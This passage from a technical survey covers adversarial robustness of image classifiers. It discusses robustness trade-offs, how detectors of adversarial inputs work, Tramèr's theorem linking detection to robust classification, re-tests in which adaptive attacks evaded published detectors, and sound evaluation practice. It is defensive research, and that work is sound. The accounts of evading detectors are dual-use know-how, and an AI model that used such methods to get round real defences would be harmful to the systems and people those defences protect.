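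With this much data, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in TRADES also changed. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered the smaller transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Its robust accuracy peaked at $\beta = 3$ and was half a point lower at $\beta = 6$ than at $\beta = 2$. A strong consistency term can therefore reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness.

Progress on ImageNet has been slower. In Bunzel's comparison, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the difference was just under 14 points. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average over all years. One robust model was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but Bunzel took the counterpart's accuracy from an older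 training recipe that has since been improved.

Work published in 2026 still treats the trade-off as unsolved. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised ResNet-18's accuracy under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered its clean accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for training images on which adversarial training wastes effort, and singled out those whose label an attacker could change with a tenth of the usual budget. Shrinking the training perturbations for these images hardly affected robustness, and a suitable smaller size improved clean accuracy. Shrinking them for the remaining images greatly weakened the network.

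Their method therefore uses smaller perturbations for images near a boundary. It also adds a consistency loss meant to make the internal representation change along with the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same, whereas Waseda and colleagues' AR-AT trains the representation not to change. Both methods improved on TRADES in their own tests, so it remains unclear which property of the representation accounts for the improvement.

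More data and larger models may not close the remaining robustness gap either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with both but levelled off near 90%, partly because some perturbations within the budget change an image so much that people misclassify it too.

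## How do detectors recognise adversarial inputs, and how well do they work?

A network with separate branches needs a detector to choose between them, and a single-path network can use one to reject suspicious images. A detector's score can come from the network's activations, the distance to familiar data, the disagreement between two predictions, or the class scores.

Setting the threshold doesn't require adversarial inputs. The usual method is to score clean images that were kept out of training and pick the value that only 5% of them exceed. The false-positive rate is then about 5% on similar images, but the true-positive rate still depends on the attack.

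### A classifier trained on internal activations

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a small subnetwork that branches off the classifier at one of its layers. Building it takes four steps:

1. Train the classifier on clean images as usual.
2. Attack it to make an adversarial version of every training image.
3. Freeze the classifier's weights and attach the subnetwork.
4. Train the subnetwork to output 0 for clean images and 1 for adversarial ones.

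The subnetwork's output estimates the probability that an input is adversarial. Besides the classifier, the system has to store only the subnetwork's weights, and the extra work per image is small because the classifier computes the activations anyway. A threshold of 0.5 suits the training data, which contains equal numbers of adversarial and clean inputs. When attacks are rare, a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms.

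The gates in Gated Batch Normalisation are detectors of this kind. Xu, Evans and Qi introduced a different kind of detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017). They objected that training a detector on adversarial inputs takes a lot of computation and tends to overfit it to the attacks that produced those inputs.

### Distance from the training data

A detector can instead measure how far an image's features lie from those of clean training images. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance for this. Let $h(x)$ be the list of activations in a late layer, $\mu_k$ its average over the training images of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

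$$M(x) = \min_k\,(h(x)-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_k).$$

For example, suppose there are two features, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within a class, and that the nearest class has its mean at $(0,0)$. Then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An image with features $(1,1)$ scores 1.1, and one with features $(1,-1)$ scores 10, although both are the same straight-line distance from the mean. The two features usually rise and fall together, so an image with one high and the other low is unusual. A threshold of 6 flags the second image but not the first. If the features follow a normal distribution, it also flags about 5% of clean images in this class.

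The detector stores one mean feature vector per class and one matrix. For ten classes and 512 features, that is 5,120 numbers for the means and 262,144 for the matrix. Each test image needs one pass through the network and ten distance calculations. The method fails if an attack moves the image's features close to the mean of the wrong class, because the distance is then small.

### Disagreement after a harmless change

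Feature squeezing simplifies the image and checks whether the prediction changes. One squeezer stores each colour value with fewer bits. With three bits, only eight levels remain, and every value from 92 to 108 becomes 109. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can only move a red value of 100 within that range, so the squeezed value stays the same. Another squeezer, median filtering, replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood.

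If $s(x)$ is the squeezed image and $p_k$ the probability of class $k$, the score is

$$D(x)=\sum_k \big|p_k(x)-p_k(s(x))\big| ,$$

which ranges from 0 to 2. With several squeezers, the detector takes the largest score. Suppose a network gives an image 90% for dog and 10% for cat, and squeezing changes these to 20% and 80%. The score is 1.4. The detector needs no training and stores only a threshold, but every squeezer requires another pass through the network.

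Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, aimed to reject 5% of clean images and set thresholds of 1.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.41 for photographs of traffic signs. The traffic-sign threshold rejected almost 10%. The CIFAR-10 threshold had to be high because their classifier was only 76.8% accurate, and squeezing often changed its output on clean images too.

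Their own detector collects the class probabilities for several distorted copies of an image and compares them with the average for the predicted class. Against the C&W attack, which searches for a very small change that alters the label, it reached an AUROC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.823 for feature squeezing. Feature squeezing did better against a large one-step attack, scoring 0.749 compared with 0.675. Neither attack was designed to evade the detectors.

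A second model can replace the distorted copy. Han, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, take the label $y$ from the main classifier and use $1-g_y(x)$ as the score, where $g_y(x)$ is the probability that an auxiliary classifier gives to that label. If the main classifier chooses dog and the auxiliary one gives dog 3%, the score is 0.97. The two models have to differ enough that an attack on the main one does not lead both to the same wrong label. When an attack fooled an ordinary VGG19, a convolutional network, an ordinary ResNet-34 often agreed with the wrong label, but a vision transformer and an adversarially trained ResNet-34 did not.

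The models can even perform different tasks. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.85 for every pair of models, and above 0.95 for most, when either model was attacked. Here, pairs with similar architectures worked best because an attack on one model also disturbed the other and made their outputs inconsistent.

A network with dual batch normalisation already contains two classifiers that could be compared this way. But in the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255, the two classifiers differ by about 12 points in clean accuracy, so a detector that flagged every disagreement would wrongly flag at least 12% of clean images.

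### Weak confidence or energy in the output

The cheapest detectors use only the class scores. One flags an image when the highest class probability is low. Another uses the energy,

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

and flags an image when it is high, meaning that the scores are weak overall. Class scores of 10, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 99.95% and an energy of −10.0. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 give 66.5% and −3.4. Raising those last three scores to 6, 5 and 4 leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −6.4, so energy contains information that the probabilities lack. Both methods store only a threshold and add almost no computation.

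These scores are good at recognising unfamiliar images. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.912 for energy, 0.907 for the highest class probability and 0.897 for the Mahalanobis distance when a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown images very unlike its training data. But unfamiliar images tend to produce weak scores by accident, whereas an attacker can search for images that produce strong ones.

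Whether an attack lowers a network's confidence depends on how far it pushes the image past the decision boundary. Cennamo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 84.1% confidence on clean images but 44.9% on C&W images, because C&W can stop just past the boundary. Under a large one-step attack, its confidence was 78.9%. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can make a network more confident than it was on the clean image. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) therefore also tested the reverse rule, which flags images with unusually low uncertainty. The paper notes that this rule is not a general defence, because it relies on knowing that the attack made the network very confident.

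### Detectors from 2026

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida et al., 2026) turns the network's whole computation for one image into a graph. The nodes are the channels or neurons that respond strongly to the image, and the edges carry the weights that connect them. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. The idea is that an attack disturbs how activity spreads from layer to layer, which a detector attached to a single layer could miss.

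On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace had an AUROC between 0.9945 and 0.9998, depending on the attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 89% of images from one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than nine times the usual 8/255, which makes detection much easier. The attacker did not know about the detector. Building a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image in the reported measurements, although another passage in the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds. Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the method mainly for offline analysis.

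Detectors that read internal activations normally stop working when someone replaces the classifier. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this by splitting the detector into two parts. Small projection layers, specific to one classifier, convert its activations at each of four depths into a list of 128 numbers. A graph network then checks the four lists for suspicious relationships. To move the detector to a new classifier, the method keeps the graph network fixed and trains new projection layers, plus a small correction that uses the old classifier's activations for the same image. Both classifiers therefore have to run at test time.

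They tested this on three datasets and three pairs of ordinarily trained networks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The adapted detector had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network and 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation. A value below 0.5 means that the unadapted detector usually scored clean images higher than adversarial ones. With only 1% of the training data for the new network, training from scratch worked better, with an AUROC of 0.789 compared with 0.764 for adaptation.

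GraphRectify had the hardest test of these detectors, because the attacks on it tried to fool the classifier and the detector together. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.915, but at a fixed threshold of 0.5 its accuracy across all the tests was 70.8%. A one-step attack evaded it better (AUROC 0.836) than a 100-step attack did (0.912). A longer search should find inputs that evade the detector at least as well, so stronger attacks might lower these figures.

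*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) doesn't need access to the network. It measures the power that a microcontroller draws while running a small classifier, on the theory that unusual activations change the pattern of power use. Before deployment, the user records power use for about 100 clean inputs per class, filters out noise, keeps one recording as the template for that class and stores how strongly the others correlate with it. At test time, the detector correlates the new recording with the template for the predicted class. A statistical test then gives the probability that a clean input would produce a result that unusual, and the detector raises an alarm if that probability is below $10^{-5}$.

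In 318,400 tests on two microcontrollers, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The published formula for the test does not fit this result well. It is

$$t=\frac{\bar r-r_{\text{test}}}{s/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ stored correlations, and $r_{\text{test}}$ is the new one. With $n=100$, a clean input just one standard deviation from the mean gives $t=10$, far past the alarm threshold. The formula would flag more than half of all clean inputs, so the actual calculation was probably different.

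Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew the threshold and weakened the perturbation until the detector stopped flagging the input. By then the input no longer fooled the classifier. But this attacker did not search for perturbations that imitate a clean power pattern, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a determined attacker.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues ask whether trusted clean images can account for the network's response to a new one. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each image rises and falls. For a trusted image $z_i$ with label $y_i$ and a test image $x$ with predicted label $\hat y$, they calculate the correlation

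$$\rho_i = \mathrm{Corr}_{\theta}\big(L(f_\theta(z_i),y_i),\;L(f_\theta(x),\hat y)\big)$$

over the changed weights $\theta$. If the network recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a change that weakens its response to wings should raise the loss on most pictures of aeroplanes together. An adversarial image that it labels as an aeroplane for some other reason should follow this pattern less closely.

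On an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this functional attribution method had an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for a one-step attack. None of the attacks took the detector into account. These results come from a version that needs all the test images at once because it also compares them with each other. This may help it detect adversarial images that form a recognisable group, but a single one among thousands of clean images could be harder to find. In backdoor experiments on a similar network, the method took about 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 weight changes on a high-end graphics processor. Users can set the threshold from the trusted images, for example so that it flags 5% of them.

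### Does adversarial training make detection easier or harder?

The four detectors from 2026 were tested on ordinarily trained networks, so their results do not show how well they work on adversarially trained ones. Han and colleagues state that most existing detectors become less effective on adversarially trained networks. The few direct comparisons give different results depending on the signal the detector uses.

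Adversarial training helped most with a detector that uses the margin, the gap between the highest class score and the next. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start from a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose the scores change by at most $L$ times the distance between two images, and an attack within the budget $\epsilon$ turns the correct label into class $k$. On the clean image, class $k$ was not ahead of every other class, so its margin was zero or negative. The attack can raise that margin by at most $cL\epsilon$, where $c$ is a fixed constant. The margin of the attacked image therefore satisfies

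$$0 \le f_k(x+\delta)-\max_{j\neq k} f_j(x+\delta) \le cL\epsilon .$$

A detector that flags every image with a margin up to $cL\epsilon$ catches every successful attack within the budget, but it can also flag clean images. If the limit is 2, for example, a clean image with a margin of 1 causes a false alarm. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the detector. Nobody can calculate a useful value of $L$ for ordinary networks, so the method estimates it for each image, and the guarantee covers only some images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 VGG16, the detectors caught all the attacks tried, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of those attacks.

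Adversarial training widens the margins of clean images, which reduces false alarms. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, it cut the VGG16 detector's false-positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2% while the true-positive rate stayed at 99% or more. A system that rejected about a third of its clean images would still be impractical for most uses.

The confidence figures from Bai and colleagues fit this result. Successful attacks did not lower their ordinary classifier's confidence, whereas their robust classifier had much lower confidence on attacked images it misclassified than on clean images it classified correctly. However, its confidence was even lower on clean images it misclassified, so low confidence may indicate a difficult image as much as an attacked one.

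Han and colleagues' detector looks for disagreement between the main classifier and an auxiliary model. Adversarially training the main classifier had little effect on how well this worked. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 0.9929 with an ordinary main classifier and 0.9930 with an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, it fell from 0.9831 to 0.9681. The attacks targeted only the main classifier, and an attacker who also targeted the auxiliary model could evade detection more often.

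Cennamo and colleagues' older comparison gave mixed results. The table shows AUROC before and after they retrained their classifiers partly on adversarial images.

| Dataset and detector | C&W, before | C&W, after | Large one-step attack, before | Large one-step attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, feature squeezing | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| CIFAR-10, several distorted copies | 0.966 | 0.967 | 0.675 | 0.784 |
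| Traffic signs, feature squeezing | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.895 |
| Traffic signs, several distorted copies | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.741 | 0.928 |

After retraining, small perturbations to traffic-sign images became harder to detect and large ones easier. The retraining lasted only a few epochs and used a one-step attack, and the CIFAR-10 classifier still classified only 14.2% of C&W images correctly afterwards. These results are therefore weak evidence about networks that are actually robust.

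*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers, and tests it against an adaptive attack on three adversarially trained classifiers. The system succeeds on an attacked image if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of misclassified attacked images that the detector flagged.

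| Classifier's robust accuracy | Attacked images flagged | Attacked images handled successfully | Misclassified attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% | 76% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% | 71% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% | 62% |

The detector improved all three systems. As the classifier became more robust, the detector's overall detection rate showed no clear trend, but it caught a smaller share of the successful attacks. These are the attacks that matter, since the classifier already handles the others. For the most robust classifier, the detector was more likely to miss images that the classifier also got wrong, which made the combined system five points worse than if their errors had been independent. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

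### Why successful attacks on a robust network may look different

Part of the difference comes from which images can be attacked successfully. An attacker can fool an ordinary network on almost any image, including those the network classifies easily. A robust network resists many attacks, and those that succeed tend to be on images that were already close to a decision boundary. A detector then has to distinguish these attacked images from clean images that are also hard for the network to classify.

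Adversarial training can also shrink the difference in activations that some detectors use to recognise an attack. Waseda and colleagues found that a network trained with TRADES represented an attacked image much like the original.

Perturbations that fool a robust network may also contain more features of the wrong class. An ordinary network can change its label because of a pattern that means nothing to a person, but a robust network should need stronger evidence. Argos, the detector in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021), generates new views of an image from the predicted label and looks for a mismatch. It was less effective on clean images that the classifier had misclassified, because those often resemble the wrong class. Attacks on robust networks could be hard to detect for the same reason, but the experiment did not test them.

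*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that predicts what pixel values should be and looks for deviations. The detector had more trouble with attacks on an adversarially retrained network. Preliminary tests suggested that these attacks changed pixels more uniformly, which kept them closer to the predicted values, but the paper omits the details for lack of space.

There is too little evidence to say whether adversarial training helps or hurts detection in general. Margins are a clear reason to expect fewer false alarms, but similar internal representations are a reason to expect more missed attacks. A network with dual batch normalisation would be well suited to comparing the two effects because its clean and robust branches share filters, but nobody appears to have tested the same detector on both branches.

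## How hard is detection when the attacker knows the detector?

Most published detection rates come from attacks that target only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector needs a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score below its threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that robust detection and robust classification are equivalent up to computing time and a factor of two in the perturbation budget, although many researchers have treated detection as the easier problem.

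### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one function $f_{\text{det}}$, which returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$ for rejection. For a budget $\epsilon$, the function is robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if

$$f_{\text{det}}(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\text{det}}(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } \hat x \text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon .$$

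The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. The second allows the system to reject an altered image or label it correctly, but not to accept it with a wrong label.

From any such function, Tramèr builds a classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ that never rejects. Given an image $\hat x$, which may or may not be attacked, it works as follows:

1. Run $f_{\text{det}}$ on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, output that label.
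2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f_{\text{det}}$ accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, output a random label.

The theorem is that the robust accuracy of $f_{\text{clf}}$ at budget $\epsilon/2$ is at least as high as that of $f_{\text{det}}$ at budget $\epsilon$. To prove it, take an image $x$ at which $f_{\text{det}}$ is robust, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If $f_{\text{det}}$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f_{\text{det}}$ rejects $\hat x$, the search begins. It always has something to find, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f_{\text{det}}$ accepts $x$. The search may find a different image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

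$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon .$$

So $x'$ is in the region where $f_{\text{det}}$ never accepts a wrong label, and $f_{\text{det}}$ labels it $y$. The new classifier is therefore correct for every $\hat x$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. On clean images it repeats every label that $f_{\text{det}}$ gives, so it is at least as accurate there.

A single colour value shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the value is 100 and $f_{\text{det}}$ is robust at 8/255, which covers values from 92 to 108. An attacker with half that budget can raise the value to 104. The search spans 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays inside the covered range. If the attacker could raise the value to 106, the search would span 102 to 110, so it would miss the original value and could go outside the covered range.

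Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect two flipped bits because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, because two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an attacked version $\hat x$ of a clean image $x$ with a wrong label. The classifier would then give that wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $\hat x$ and $x$. But that point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is correct. However, the detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier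 is robust there, so its clean accuracy is no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What the theorem implies

The constructed classifier's search makes it too slow to use. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine whole-number values, which gives about $10^{2931}$ candidate images. A gradient search might find an accepted image quickly, but it isn't guaranteed to find one, and the proof requires that guarantee.

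The theorem gives a specific classifier that needs no training data beyond what the detector used. A claim about a detector is therefore also a claim about a slow classifier trained on the same data. This is a stronger result than the existence of some robust classifier, which few people doubt, since human vision is robust to such small changes. The theorem does not imply that robust detection is impossible, or that anyone can turn a good detector into a practical classifier.

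Such a slow classifier would be more surprising if extra computation could not make classifiers more robust, and Tramèr gives two reasons to doubt that it can. First, other researchers proved for a synthetic problem that more robustness requires more data, however much computation is available. Second, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its failures on test images do not seem to come from a shortage of computation.

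More recent theory weakens this argument a little. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that on some tasks a defence that computes more after seeing the input is strictly stronger than any fixed model. But they built these tasks from cryptographic tools, and each input in them can have many correct answers, so the result does not show that a slow search would help an image classifier.

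The theorem also extends some limits on classifiers to detectors. For certain tasks, other researchers have proved that an accurate classifier cannot be robust at some budget $\epsilon$. The theorem then implies that an accurate detector cannot be robust at $2\epsilon$. (Tramèr prints $\epsilon/2$, apparently by mistake.) Letting a model reject inputs therefore does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, although the trade-off may appear only at larger budgets.

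The same reasoning shows how hard the router's task is in a network with two branches. The ResNet-18 with dual batch normalisation trained at 8/255 has 94.91% clean accuracy on its clean branch. A perfect router would send every clean image to that branch, and would send every altered image within the 8/255 budget that fools the clean branch to the robust branch. Rejecting every image sent to the robust branch would then give a detector that is robust on 94.91% of images at 8/255. This would imply a slow classifier with 94.91% robust accuracy at 4/255, which would have been a breakthrough when Tramèr wrote, because the best classifier trained without extra data then reached about 79% at that budget.

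### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, Tramèr added them up to get a lower bound:

$$\text{accuracy with rejection} \ge 1-(\text{clean error}+\text{false-positive rate}+\text{share of attacks missed}).$$

One CIFAR-10 detector from 2021 had a clean error of 5% and missed 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 20%. Its claimed accuracy with rejection was therefore at least 56% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 4.0. This implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best known classifier reached 10% at that budget.

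The table compares this claim with three others, one each from the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, feature squeezing, and the statistical test in *The Odds are Odd* (2019).

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
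| 2021 detector | CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. Later classifiers have still not reached the 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 that the Mahalanobis claim implies. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28%, even at the smaller budget of 8/255.

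An attacker can still circumvent a detector that passes this check. *The Odds are Odd* made a claim modest enough to pass, but Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented its detector in 2020.

Claims backed by a mathematical proof fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% guaranteed accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector reached similar accuracy at twice those budgets, with 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. With current methods, a rejection option therefore seems to double the budget a system can withstand, roughly as the theorem predicts.

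### How detectors have fared in re-tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Detectors that used a second neural network, including the subnetwork that reads a classifier's internal activations, did worst. The most resistant detector looked for disagreement between randomised copies of the network. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

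Few researchers tested their defences against informed attackers in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, even though nearly all of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) re-tested four more detectors and reduced the accuracy of every protected classifier to 0%, with a detection AUROC below 0.5. Only 2% of attacks had succeeded against one of these detectors in its original evaluation. In the re-test, all of them succeeded at a false-positive rate of 5%, and more than 90% still did when the threshold was strict enough to flag half of all clean images.

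*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have shown more than thirty published defences of all kinds to be ineffective. This is a good reason to doubt a new detector that only its designers have attacked. It does not prove that every detector fails, since researchers choose which defences to re-test.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compared older detectors with a new one. They trained a second classifier, the verifier, to check the first one's answers. Like Han and colleagues' detector, theirs rejects an image when the verifier gives the first classifier's label a low probability. They attacked each detector directly at 8/255. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

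| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Classifier trained on internal activations | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Energy | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Highest class probability | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The verifier did better because it trained on attacks that targeted it. Without this training, its AUROC in one CIFAR-10 experiment fell from 0.817 to 0.010. During training it learned to recover the correct label of each attacked image, so it is also an adversarially trained classifier. This fits Tramèr's theorem, since the only detector in the table with any real robustness gets it from robust classification. The verifier's results are also plausible by Tramèr's check, because on CIFAR-10 they imply a classifier with about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below what existing classifiers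 achieve.

### What a sound evaluation reports

Evaluators should attack the classifier and the detector together, and count an attack as successful only if the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it. Tramèr recommends reporting the resulting accuracy with rejection, which readers can compare directly with the robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers.

Detection results should be reported at a fixed false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting at least the true-positive rate at 1% false positives, because a single accuracy figure can hide many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, one detector they tested flagged 70% of attacks only if it also flagged 40% of clean images. The verifier caught 38.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% false positives, but only 21.5% at 1%. *A Few Large Shifts* reports the accuracy of the whole system at ten false-positive rates, from 5% to 50%,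 so readers can choose the one that suits their application.

A detector can miss most attacks of a type it wasn't trained on. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested it on an $\ell_2$ attack. At 5% false positives, it caught 2.7% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN, but 62.0% on STL-10. The attack budget may explain part of this. The $\ell_2$ limit was 3.0, but changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, so the unseen attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was also larger. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so if used at full size, the same limit is stricter than the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

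A weak attack can make any detector look good, so the evaluation also needs evidence that the attack worked. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that at least 96.4% of their attacks fooled the classifier and that every altered image stayed within the budget. *A Few Large Shifts* examines the gradients its attack relied on and adds an attack that uses none. An implausibly good result also suggests a weak attack. The 2021 detector in Tramèr's survey appeared to withstand changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another, so the test attack must have been too weak.

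Averages can also hide the inputs on which a defence is weakest. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) deliberately mislabelled 1% of the training images and measured how easily a small perturbation restored the original label. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard attack fooled the network on 36.82% of the images it had classified correctly. A perturbation within the same budget restored the original label on 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose images near a decision boundary and the original label suits the picture. But the audit also separated defences that looked alike in standard tests. With TRADES, whose robust accuracy was within two points of the first network's, perturbations restored the original label on 64.29% of such images.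 Jung and Szyller tested only classifiers, but a detector's average could hide weak points in the same way.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector with some robustness can produce alarms that are nearly all false. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 40% of adversarial inputs with a false-positive rate of 5%, about what the verifier achieved under direct attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. The detector raises 40 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

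$$\frac{40}{40+4995}\approx 0.8\%.$$

At the verifier's stricter setting for CIFAR-10, which catches 21.5% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real rises only to about 2%. A detector that catches 40% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, or one false alarm per 2,500 clean images, for half its alarms to be real.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to look at every flagged image, 125 false alarms for each real one are probably too many. If the system rejects flagged images, it refuses 5% of legitimate inputs. False alarms do much less harm if the detector only chooses which branch labels the image, since the robust branch still labels most clean images correctly. Missed attacks then become the larger problem, because 60% of adversarial images would still go to the clean branch.

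### Do real attackers know that much?

Defenders can reply that real attackers rarely have a full copy of the system. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge: those unaware of the detector, those who know its type but not its parameters, and those who know everything. Some detectors work well against unaware attackers, and one caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits. But even at this level, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. Attackers at the middle level still beat the randomised detector 90% of the time on handwritten digits.

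Attackers' lack of expertise may protect a system for a while, but this protection weakens as AI agents improve. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents the paper and code for a defence and asked them to break it. In early 2025 the best agent broke 21% of real implementations, and another agent broke 75% of simplified versions written for teaching. Agents have become far more capable since then.

Detection can be useful even if an expert could evade it, because an imperfect detector might still reveal a careless attacker. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) treats detection as a goal of its own, because when a robust classifier labels an attacked image correctly, its operator does not learn that anyone is attacking.

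### Detection over a stream of inputs

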